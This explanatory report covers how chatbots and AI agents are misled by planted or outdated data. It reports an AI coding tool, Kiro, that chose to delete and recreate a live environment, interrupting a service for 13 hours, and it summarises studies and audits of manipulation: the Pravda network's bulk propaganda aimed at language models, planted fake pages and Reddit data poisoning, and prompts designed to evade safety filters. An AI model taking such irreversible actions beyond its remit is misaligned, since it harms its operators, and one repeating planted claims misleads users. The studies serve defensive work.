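The Pravda network, named after the Russian word for "truth", consists of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day (Sadeghi and Blachez, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Few people read them. DW reports that some Pravda pages have about 1,000 visitors a month, while the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT has more than 14.4 million visits.

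The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, concluded in February 2025 that the network's most likely audience was automated. It based this on the network's rapid growth and on how awkward the sites are for people to use, as quoted in Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

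This evidence is circumstantial. The sites may have few readers because they are bad, and propagandists have a reason to exaggerate their influence to the officials who pay them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Pravda links also reach people through Wikipedia and the notes that users add to posts on X. The evidence of intent is better for another Russian operation. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Bloomberg obtained internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation, that describe plans to influence chatbots with Wikipedia-style sites and about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany.

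The network's articles can also end up in training data, so the developers of one European language model filtered out the network's domains, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026).

### One third or one in twenty

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. It put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The Decoder reported that 33% of the 450 answers repeated the claim, 48% debunked it, and the rest were inconclusive.

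In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also objected that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and that it counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

For their own test, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five matched very specific Pravda stories. The researchers ran each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were replies to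 NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones.

The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which there is little reliable material, so that a search returns whatever exists. A test's result then depends on how many of its questions fall into a void. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 40% of its answers on poorly covered topics and 2% of the others. If 10% of the questions concern poorly covered topics, the overall rate is:

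0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

If 80% do, the rate is 32.4%, although the chatbot is the same.

Data voids cannot explain the whole gap between the two studies, because ten of the 13 prompts in the smaller one were also narrow. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten prompts, the rate for them would be 21 in 320, or less than 7%. The wording of NewsGuard's questions probably accounts for much of the rest. A chatbot that corrects a false claim when asked about it neutrally may still write an article based on that claim if asked. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and their error rates vary widely. In its August 2025 audit, Inflection's chatbot gave false answers 57% of the time and Gemini 17%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

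NewsGuard's figure therefore measures how chatbots handle hostile questions better than it measures what most users see. The 5% figure does not describe ordinary use either, because every prompt concerned a known false claim.

The smaller study also shows why citations are a poor measure of false answers. Gemini produced about two thirds of the false answers, but almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim.

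Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information are a greater problem than foreign manipulation. That is reasonable for the network's copied articles, which cover both popular and obscure topics, but the two explanations are compatible. A publisher that produces 10,000 articles a day will fill many gaps without targeting them, and someone who invents an event creates a new gap, because news outlets rarely report that an event did not happen.

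### Audits from 2026

The Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for disinformation risk, tested chatbots on invented events of this kind in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. It had not, so only Russian state-aligned sites covered the supposed capture. The French model Mistral Large once answered "Yes". Asked eight times, it gave four different kinds of answer, from repeating the claim as fact to saying there was no evidence for it. Asking each question only once can therefore give a misleading result.

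NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, of how chatbots responded to 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, summarises a report by the British think tank Demos on how five models handled material from a sanctioned Russian operation. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, that counted citations.

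| Audit | Questions about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD, March | Global conflicts | State-aligned source appears | 57% |
| Demos, July | One Russian operation's claims | Answer serves the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August | Recent false claims | Claim not clearly debunked | About 25% |
| GDI, October | Claims in known data voids | Claim repeated, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |

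GDI's rates are the highest partly because it looked for data voids and partly because it also counted answers that repeated a claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Those answers made up about 20% and 34% of all their answers about false or contested claims, which is still high but less than half of the headline figures.

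NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search. The six chatbots challenged false claims more often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above those results challenged them less often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such queries are rare, and that many supposed failures included useful context and links. The objection is fair for everyday error rates, but a manipulator needs to influence only the answers to those rare queries.

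### A contest that never happened

In 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. He invented a contest in South Dakota, ranked himself first, and listed both fictitious reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Gizmodo points out that the topic was an almost perfect data void, since hardly anyone had searched for it.

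Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to its AI answers, according to *Google AI Spam Policy* (Corbeels, 2026).

When a Business Insider reporter tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, the chatbot still named Germain, who thinks other pages had strengthened his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, a correction can make a false claim easier to find. But the researcher Morgan Wack told NPR that fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data.

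Commercial pages use the same method. Germain cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers about the best product in a category cited a list in which a company ranked itself first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October, Google's AI Overviews were citing such lists 38% less. Of the AI answers that did use them, 83% left out the company that had ranked itself first, so a model can evidently use a page without repeating its ranking.

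False health information could do more harm. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, Swedish researchers invented an eye disease, bixonimania, and planted two blog posts and two research papers about it in early 2024. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot presented the disease as real. Germain also found an AI answer about a medical product that drew on a company's fake study.

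### Ranking and blocking sources

Search engines can rank known propaganda sites lower or block them. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose searches returned those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Ten answers agreed with the false claim without the list and 13 did with it, but the sample is too small to show any real difference. Sites not on the list may have carried the same stories, which could explain why agreement didn't fall.

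The Demos report found 437 links to the operation's material across a group of sites that made one source look like many. If a chatbot treats ten copies of a claim as ten confirmations, an error in the original makes all ten wrong, which is a common-cause failure. Tracing a claim to its first publisher before counting sources would help. Ranking sources by domain also fails when strangers can write on a trusted site. In June 2026, after users planted fake stories on Reddit, DuckDuckGo's AI search reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, according to the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026).

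### What links can show

Germain says people click links much less often once they have an AI answer, and that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. At that rate, an answer with nine claims would have a 65% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, if the errors were independent.

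A chatbot's answer can mislead even when it names a respected source. In NPR's tests, Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, but the claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

### Declining to answer

Chatbots used to decline many questions about news and politics. By August 2025 they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts, and the share of answers with false information had risen from 18% to 35% in a year. Some of that increase probably came from questions the chatbots would previously have declined.

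Declining whenever sources are thin would also block true answers about new events and small towns. If a share *p* of the answers on such topics would be false, declining is better when:

*p* × harm of a false answer > (1 − *p*) × benefit of a true one

When *p* is 10%, the answers do more harm than good overall only if a false answer does more than nine times as much harm as a true one does good. That is plausible for a question about a drug dose but not for one about a restaurant.

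A chatbot can often give a useful answer without endorsing the claim. When asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim of its capture to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that it had found no independent confirmation. The placement of such a warning also matters. Meta AI said it could not find official confirmation of its claim about the soldiers, but only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would never reach.

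## AI agents acting on out-of-date documents

An AI agent may act on what it has read before anyone sees it, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's answer that relies on a bad web page. Many of the documents agents use at work are a company's own instructions and notes, which nobody has slanted but which may be years out of date. In March 2026, Amazon described an incident on its shopping site in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an old internal wiki.

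### The incident at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site failed several times within a week in early March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents" in recent months. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Amazon disputed the article in a statement published on 11 March. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools, in which an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

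Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI because its systems let an engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant, replies that the tool gave bad advice after reading outdated documents, and that there were too few safeguards to contain the result. Both accounts fit the same events. Correcting the outdated page, questioning the advice or limiting the change to a small part of the site could each have prevented or reduced the harm.

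It is unclear how much harm the wiki incident caused. According to internal documents described by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV, Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger a disruption on 2 March that caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. A separate outage on 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, after someone deployed a change without going through the formal approval process. If only one incident involved AI, as Amazon says, the wiki incident was probably the one on 2 March.

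Amazon also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI tools. The documents describe a 90-day programme in which two people must review each change to about 335 critical systems. Both can be true, because that rule would apply whether or not an engineer used AI.

The statement does not describe the wiki page or what the engineer changed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes it as blaming "an agent", but the wording on Amazon's page is "an AI tool", so the tool may have only answered a question. Either way, a person made the change and had a last chance to notice the mistake. An agent with permission to change the site directly would remove that chance.

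### From an old page to an action

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to cut its storage costs by deleting unused databases (the example is invented):

1. **Search.** The agent searches the wiki for unused databases. A page from 2023 ranks first because its wording matches the request. A 2025 announcement that the refunds team has started using the database "orders-old" never mentions the word "unused", so it ranks far down.
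2. **Read.** The software gives the agent the text of the 2023 page without its edit history.
3. **Infer.** The page lists orders-old as an unused copy. The agent concludes that deleting it is safe, which nobody had written.
4. **Act.** The agent deletes the database. The command succeeds, just as it would if nobody needed the data.
5. **Store.** The agent saves a note for later jobs that databases ending in "-old" are unused copies and safe to delete.

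The note is more dangerous than the wiki page because it covers more databases, has a newer date and does not link to its source. If someone corrects the wiki page the next day, the note stays as it is, and another agent may rely on it a month later and delete "customers-old".

A person who opened the 2023 page might notice signs that it is old, such as the name of a colleague who has left or a screenshot of software the company has replaced. The agent's report contains none of these clues. It is written in the present tense and would look the same if the agent had checked the database that morning.

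### One old document against a correct answer

Models that answer a question correctly on their own often get it wrong when given an outdated document. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had reversed. For example, doctors used to give beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally. The researchers first asked each model the questions without any document, then repeated the ones it had answered correctly, adding one genuine but outdated document.

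When given an out-of-date document, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers. When the prompt also told them to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Larger models were no safer. Under the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct answers about software. In a separate test, one old document led GPT-5.5 to abandon 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

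A company has good reason to give an instruction like this, since its documents are usually more current than a model's training data. When the documents were up to date, the models answered correctly in 97% to 100% of trials. Retrieval is useful because models rely on the documents they are given, but this reliance also means that an out-of-date document can cause harm.

Showing models the date did little to stop them from relying on lapsed guidance. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same evidence twice, changing only the date of the question, once to when the guidance still applied and once to after it had lapsed. The two largest models switched to the new answer in only 6 and 7 of 50 cases. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may make better use of dates.

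These tests did not include a current document alongside the old one, but real searches often return both. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark for that situation, found that outdated passages substantially reduced models' accuracy even when current ones were present. It also found that models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant passages.

### Old notes in an agent's memory

An agent's own notes can go out of date without anything contradicting them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers hid both remarks in long conversation histories and gave each system three prompts: a question about whether the user still cycled to work, a request for a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day", and a request for a commuting plan that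 mentioned neither remark.

| System | Recognised that the old fact had lapsed | Rejected a request that assumed it | Applied the new fact unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22% | 63% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked about it directly, but it seldom challenged a request that relied on one. This is a serious weakness in an agent because instructions often contain assumptions. For example, a manager might ask an agent to remove "the unused copy, orders-old" when that copy is still in use. The agent should check whether the copy is in use, but the manager has already told it that it isn't.

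The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of some scenarios. In one, the system must infer from a scorpion in a user's boot that the user no longer lives in Portland, when a sensible assistant might ask whether the user had moved.

Finding an old note is often easier than updating it. The memory program LightMem retrieved the corresponding old entry in 60.5% of cases when new information arrived, but marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update. The researchers' program, CUPMEM, checks old notes whenever it writes a new one and marks them as current, outdated, replaced or uncertain. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though the gain may be smaller elsewhere because the same team designed the test and the program.

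An AI agent can be more likely to follow an outdated note when the note looks recent and plausible. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, gave four versions of Qwen3 a task such as booking a meeting room, with the correct room in the current calendar and a different one in a stored note. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain outdated note. When the researchers made the note look newer than the calendar and more plausible in other ways, it followed the note every time. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the plain note 19% of the time and the altered note 63% of the time.

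Dating the note just one day after the calendar entry caused most of this effect. The larger models read the dates correctly and applied the reasonable rule that newer information is better. But an agent's note is always newer than the page it summarises. In the database example, the 2026 note would seem more current than the refunds team's 2025 announcement, although the note's information dates from 2023.

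A note should therefore carry the date and location of its source as well as its own date. *PACMI* (2026) proposes also recording which notes depend on which source, so that correcting a page invalidates the notes based on it. Its test supplied these links in advance, so it did not show whether agents would record them reliably. Resolving conflicts between records before the model sees them also works, and gave all four Qwen3 models near-perfect accuracy in Hu and Ramachandran's tests, but it requires a way to determine which record is right.

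### The chance of meeting a wrong record

Even a well-kept collection can mislead an agent that reads a lot of it. If each record is wrong with probability *p*, an agent that relies on *n* records meets at least one wrong one with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose 1% of records are wrong. An agent that relies on 50 records has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99^50) of using at least one wrong record. The chance is about 10% with 10 records and 87% with 200.

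The formula assumes errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because a team that closes down abandons all its pages at once. As a result, fewer jobs run into an error, but those that do may run into several. An agent also can't catch these errors by comparing two abandoned pages, because the pages will agree.

Many wrong records do no lasting harm. If a page gives the old name of a software function, the program fails when the agent runs it, and the agent can look up the new name. If failures like this reveal 90% of errors, the chance that at least one of the 50 records causes an undetected error falls from 39% to about 5%.

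No later step checks for the remaining errors. Deleting orders-old produces no error message, and neither does sending a customer the terms of an expired contract. The agent may learn of the mistake only when someone complains, by which time the data may be lost or the customer may have left. The risk therefore depends on how many of the 50 records support an action that is not checked afterwards and cannot be undone.

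### Longer jobs and fewer human checks

Agents are taking on longer jobs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 this length reached up to 27 hours for public models on harder, mostly software tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

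ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the figure by a factor of 2.3, to anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Suppose an agent reads two records for every hour a job would take a person, and 1% of records are wrong. The agent has a 2% chance of reading a wrong record in a one-hour job, but a 42% chance in a 27-hour job. Each time job length doubles, a company would have to halve its share of wrong records to keep the risk the same. Few companies could do that every 3.6 months.

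An early mistake also affects more of the work. If the agent is equally likely to use the wrong record at any point, and a person reviews the job only at the end, an average of 13.5 hours' worth of work follows the mistake, some of which will depend on it. If a person reviews the job after every hour's worth of work, an average of half an hour's worth follows the mistake before the next review.

The final review is harder too. The reviewer sees a finished product and perhaps a summary, but not the 54 records behind it. Checking them at three minutes each would take 2.7 hours, only a tenth of the time a person would have needed for the whole job, but the work is tedious and mostly confirms that nothing is wrong. The Amazon engineer had only one piece of advice to check and still followed it. Someone approving 27 hours of work is unlikely to check each source more closely than the engineer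 did.

### Can agents find the errors themselves?

Busy engineers also follow old wiki pages, but a capable agent can read every page about a database in seconds, compare their dates and notice when two pages disagree. It can often check the system directly instead. In the example, the agent would have found in the database's access log that the refunds team had used it the day before. An agent that reported each conflict would improve the wiki for everyone, so giving agents longer jobs could eventually lead to fewer wrong records.

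Some evidence supports this view. Large models followed an explicit end date almost perfectly, and the larger Qwen3 models ignored a plain outdated note when current information was beside it. But these models had been given the right information. An agent that has only the old page must first suspect that it is out of date, then decide what to check. Models are still weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Deciding whether an old page still applies often needs this kind of judgement, with no automatic test for models to practise on.

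Letting agents repair records without approval could also make the records less accurate. Suppose a wiki has 10,000 pages, of which 100 are wrong. An agent corrects 90 of these but also wrongly changes 1% of the 9,900 accurate pages because they conflict with something older. The wiki now has 109 wrong pages (10 old and 99 new), and the new errors all have today's date. If the agent instead proposes its changes to someone who knows the subject, that person has a manageable 189 proposals to review, and approving only the 90 correct ones would leave just 10 wrong pages.

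### Expiry dates, owners and confirmation

Ahmed and colleagues' results support putting an explicit end date on documents, because large models can use an end date far better than a publication date. But the researchers already knew when each piece of guidance had lapsed. Whoever wrote the 2023 wiki page could not have known that the refunds team would start using the database in 2025. An expiry date on such a page can therefore only prompt someone to check it again, as with target records that expire every six months.

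The person who makes a change knows that it has happened, so requiring the refunds team to mark the old page as replaced, with a link to the new one, would be more precise than any expiry date. This works only if the team knows that the old page exists, so it is sensible to use expiry dates as well.

Ahmed and colleagues tested a search method that favours recent documents. It reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make it favour outdated documents. On many wikis, correcting a spelling mistake updates the page's date, so the date someone last confirmed the content needs a separate field.

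A named owner gives agents someone to ask and gives readers of an old page someone to send corrections to. But owners change or lose jobs. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate posts between October 2025 and January 2026, though the company denies that the cuts led to more outages. Assigning each page to a team, and reassigning the page if the team closes, is safer than relying on one person. An owner with 2,000 pages will not know most of them, so ownership is most useful for the pages that agents rely on for risky actions.

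Confirmation before irreversible actions is the most useful of these measures because, as with backdoors, it works even if nobody has found the bad data. An incident at Amazon's cloud business illustrates the risk, though nothing public links it to an out-of-date document. In December 2025 engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", interrupting a cost calculator for 13 hours, the Financial Times reports. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

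Whether human review of an agent's commands works depends on what the reviewer sees. A reviewer who sees only "Delete orders-old?" is likely to approve it quickly. A better request would add that the only evidence for deleting the database is a page last confirmed in 2023, and that someone used the database yesterday. Reviewers would pay less attention if they received too many requests, as they do with false alarms, so the agent should ask only about irreversible commands, perhaps five of the 500 in a long job.

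Making the action reversible, where possible, is better still. The agent could disconnect orders-old and wait a month before deleting it. The refunds team would notice the disconnection within hours, and an engineer could reconnect the database in minutes. A month would be too short for a database that staff open only once a year to prepare the accounts.

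## Why data checking is costly and often neglected

An internet search could have shown that the building in Minab was a school, and HMRC already held the pay records that later cleared 5,327 families. Checking a single record in these ways costs little. But nobody knows in advance which records are wrong, so an organisation has to pay to check all of them, even though most are right.

### When a check pays for itself

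Suppose that a check costs *c* per record, a share *e* of the records are wrong, the check finds a share *d* of the wrong ones, and each error it misses causes harm worth *H*. The check is worthwhile if:

*e* × *d* × *H* > *c*

If checking a record costs $5, 1% of records are wrong and the check finds 80% of them, it prevents an average of 0.008 × *H* of harm per record, where *H* is the harm per error. The check is therefore worth its cost only if *H* exceeds $5 ÷ 0.008, or $625. The table keeps the same error and detection rates and varies the harm. All dollar figures in this section are invented.

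| Record | Average harm per error | Most that a check is worth |
|---|---|---|
| A film viewer's favourite genre | $1 | 0.8 cents |
| The delivery address of a parcel | $20 | 16 cents |
| A benefit claimant's country of residence | $1,000 | $8 |
| A child's weight before a drug dose | $10,000 | $80 |

A $5 check is worthwhile only for the claimant and the child, but the film service can still run an automatic test that costs a tenth of a cent. The $10,000 figure for the child is an average, which would result if one wrong weight in 50 led to an injury costing $500,000 and the rest did no harm.

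A hospital that skips a $5 check with these error rates is implicitly valuing the average error at less than $625, even though many people dislike putting a price on an injury.

False alarms increase the harm an error must do before a check is worth its cost. If the check also flags 5% of the correct records, and staff spend $20 resolving each false alarm, the cost rises to about $6 per record and the harm must exceed $749. A second check is harder to justify because fewer errors remain. After the first check, only 0.2% of records are still wrong, so a second with the same initial cost and detection rate is worthwhile only if an error does more than $3,125 of harm, even without counting false alarms. Checkers therefore look unproductive when the data are good, and a manager who needs to cut costs may conclude that they are unnecessary.

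### Who pays and who is hurt

The formula includes all the harm, but an organisation may consider only the part it bears itself. Suppose a wrong record does $2,000 of harm, of which the organisation bears $400 in refunds and complaints. A $5 check prevents $16 of harm on average, of which the organisation would have borne only $3.20. If it leaves a million records unchecked, the organisation saves $5 million and loses $3.2 million, while everyone else loses $12.8 million.

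In this example, the organisation would gain from checking if it bore more than 31% of the harm. Compensation, fines and lawsuits can raise its share, but only if the people affected find out what happened and pursue a claim. Apart from repaying the missed benefit, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation by April 2026, which is less than 25 pence for each eligible family whose payments it had stopped.

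The same problem arises inside an organisation. If ten teams use one register and each would gain $1 from a $5 check, the check is worth twice its cost, but no team has a reason to pay for it alone. Two organisations can also each leave the checking to the other, as Palantir and the military staff who used Maven may have done.

### Data cascades

The best-known evidence of neglect dates from 2020, before chatbots were common. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 people in India, the US and four African countries who built AI for uses such as cancer diagnosis, lending and landslide detection. The researchers coined the term "data cascade" for a problem in the data that causes further problems later. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in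 one project.

In India, slight movements of roadside cameras caused a model to miss traffic violations. A model for detecting eye disease, trained on spotless images, failed on new ones that had specks of dust. Another Indian team predicted where poachers would strike, but the patrollers rejected its predictions. The team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Following the predictions could have concentrated patrols in the wrong places and left animals elsewhere exposed. Some of these failures caused by earlier data problems, known as data cascades, took two or three years to appear.

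The developers knew data mattered, but work on models brought publications and better jobs, whereas few employers tracked or rewarded improvements to data. Clients wanted impressive results quickly. University courses mostly used small, clean data sets, so graduates had little practice with the kind of data they handled at work. Teams also judged data by the accuracy of the whole system, which can show that something is wrong but not where.

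The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who described a cascade, not the share of AI projects that failed. Some cascades only wasted time, while others harmed the people the system was supposed to help.

### Interviews from 2025 and 2026

In *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, in jobs ranging from cyber security to marketing. All 15 reported problems with the accuracy and reliability of data, and 11 said it was hard to keep documentation up to date. Some companies had rushed to build models, which then did not work because the builders had misunderstood the data. Staff sometimes had to track down the people who had collected the data to find out what a field meant. Even so, many regarded updating the documentation as tedious administration.

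Participants also described incentives that discourage people from finding errors. Staff bonuses often depended on a system passing its compliance assessment, so reporting a fault could cost an employee money. Several participants thought fines helped but said companies often treat them as an acceptable risk.

For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on AI for cars and other safety-critical uses. Their teams could explain their own stage of the work, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain from the original data to the system's decisions. A defect could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct.

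AI agents have widened the gap in ownership. One data architect described a coding agent that behaved strangely after its memory became corrupted, until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. No role in the organisations was responsible for keeping such memories accurate. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, so this is an early warning rather than an established pattern.

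Interviews can explain why people neglect data, but they cannot measure how often this happens or how much harm it does. All three groups of researchers recruited partly through professional contacts, and people with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk. Sambasivan and colleagues could not watch anyone at work because of the pandemic, and McCormack and colleagues did not interview any machine learning engineers. Complaints about neglect also do not prove that a company checks too little, since some skipped checks may cost more than they would save. Still, the studies cover different countries, industries and years, and participants in all of them described data work as falling between teams or coming second to building models. This pattern is unlikely to result only from who agreed to talk.

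### What checking involves

The cheapest check is an automatic test on incoming data. A lead data scientist told McCormack and colleagues that setting quality thresholds for inputs revealed problems sooner than tracking the model's performance, and made their source easier to find. For example, if 2% of patient weights in a hospital's records are usually blank, an alert set at 5% could reveal a broken form on the first day. If an engineer spends 40 hours at $100 an hour writing such tests for a million records, the tests cost 0.4 cents per record.

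An automatic test cannot detect whether a scan labelled "healthy" shows a tumour. To estimate how common such errors are, a second expert can label a random sample without seeing the original labels. Suppose experts check 1,000 labels at $5 each and find 10 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. In the break-even formula, the harm needed to justify checking every label would then be between $350 and $1,250. This rough estimate costs $5,000, and halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many labels.

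Errors are also common in data sets that researchers rely on. Gema and colleagues (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2025) checked by hand 5,700 questions from MMLU, a popular test of language models. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or unclear wording. Of the virology questions they checked, 57% contained errors. When the best models differ by one or two percentage points on such a test, their ranking may depend on which of the answer key's errors they happen to share.

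To find mislabelled examples without checking everything, engineers can use a trained model. For each example, the model gives a probability *p* to the recorded label, from which they calculate:

loss = −ln *p*

If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives 0.02, the loss is 3.9, and a person should look at the label. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 labels, 3,000 are wrong, and 2,000 of those are among the 5,000 labels with the highest loss. Checking those 5,000 at 30 seconds each would take 42 hours, compared with 833 hours for the whole set. A random selection of 5,000 would contain only about 150 errors.

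An engineer interviewed by Gopinath and colleagues used this method on lidar data because a script could not detect misplaced lane markings and the team had too many markings to inspect by hand. The method can miss consistent errors because the model learned from the same labels. If annotators always mistake trams for buses, the model will too, and those labels will have a low loss, which is another common-cause failure. Checking a few low-loss examples against the original scene would help, as long as the person checking hasn't learned the same wrong rule.

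Data that were good when a model learned from them may stop matching what it receives later. Engineers monitor this drift by comparing the two sets. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*n*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ln(*n*ᵢ ÷ *b*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is the share of the old data in band *i*, such as a range of weights, and *n*ᵢ is the share of the new data. If half the children at a clinic used to weigh less than 15 kilograms and 70% do now, the index is 0.17. A common rule of thumb is to investigate above 0.1 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major change. A faulty scale or a new nursery next door could raise the index, so someone has to find out what changed. Sambasivan and colleagues describe a model that compared images from before and after a possible landslide and could misclassify clouds or new houses as a landslide.

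Provenance is quickest to record at the start. If noting who collected a data set and what each field means takes ten minutes, and reconstructing this later takes five hours, the note saves time on average when the chance that someone will need it is more than one in 30. Some teams in the 2020 interviews had discarded entire data sets because of poor documentation.

These methods test the records an organisation has, and are much weaker at detecting planted documents that look like ordinary text or records that are missing. The worst car crashes, for example, can destroy the equipment that should record them. A product owner told Gopinath and colleagues that a company could therefore study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10%, which the product owner estimated account for 95% of fatal accidents. Finding those cases requires an outside source, such as police or hospital records.

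### Aviation's 28-day cycle

The aviation industry pays to keep its navigation data current. Under rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, planned changes to routes, beacons and landing procedures take effect on fixed dates 28 days apart. Authorities announce these changes in advance so that publishers can prepare a new database and airlines can load it in time. They send out urgent changes, such as a runway closure, separately as notices to pilots.

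ICAO also divides data into three integrity classes according to what could happen if a value were corrupted. The table gives its traditional targets.

| Class | Chance that a corrupted value would seriously endanger a flight | Largest acceptable share of corrupted values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Very low | 1 in 1,000 | Boundary of an air traffic control region |
| Essential | Low | 1 in 100,000 | Position of a beacon along a route |
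| Critical | High | 1 in 100 million | Position of the start of a runway |

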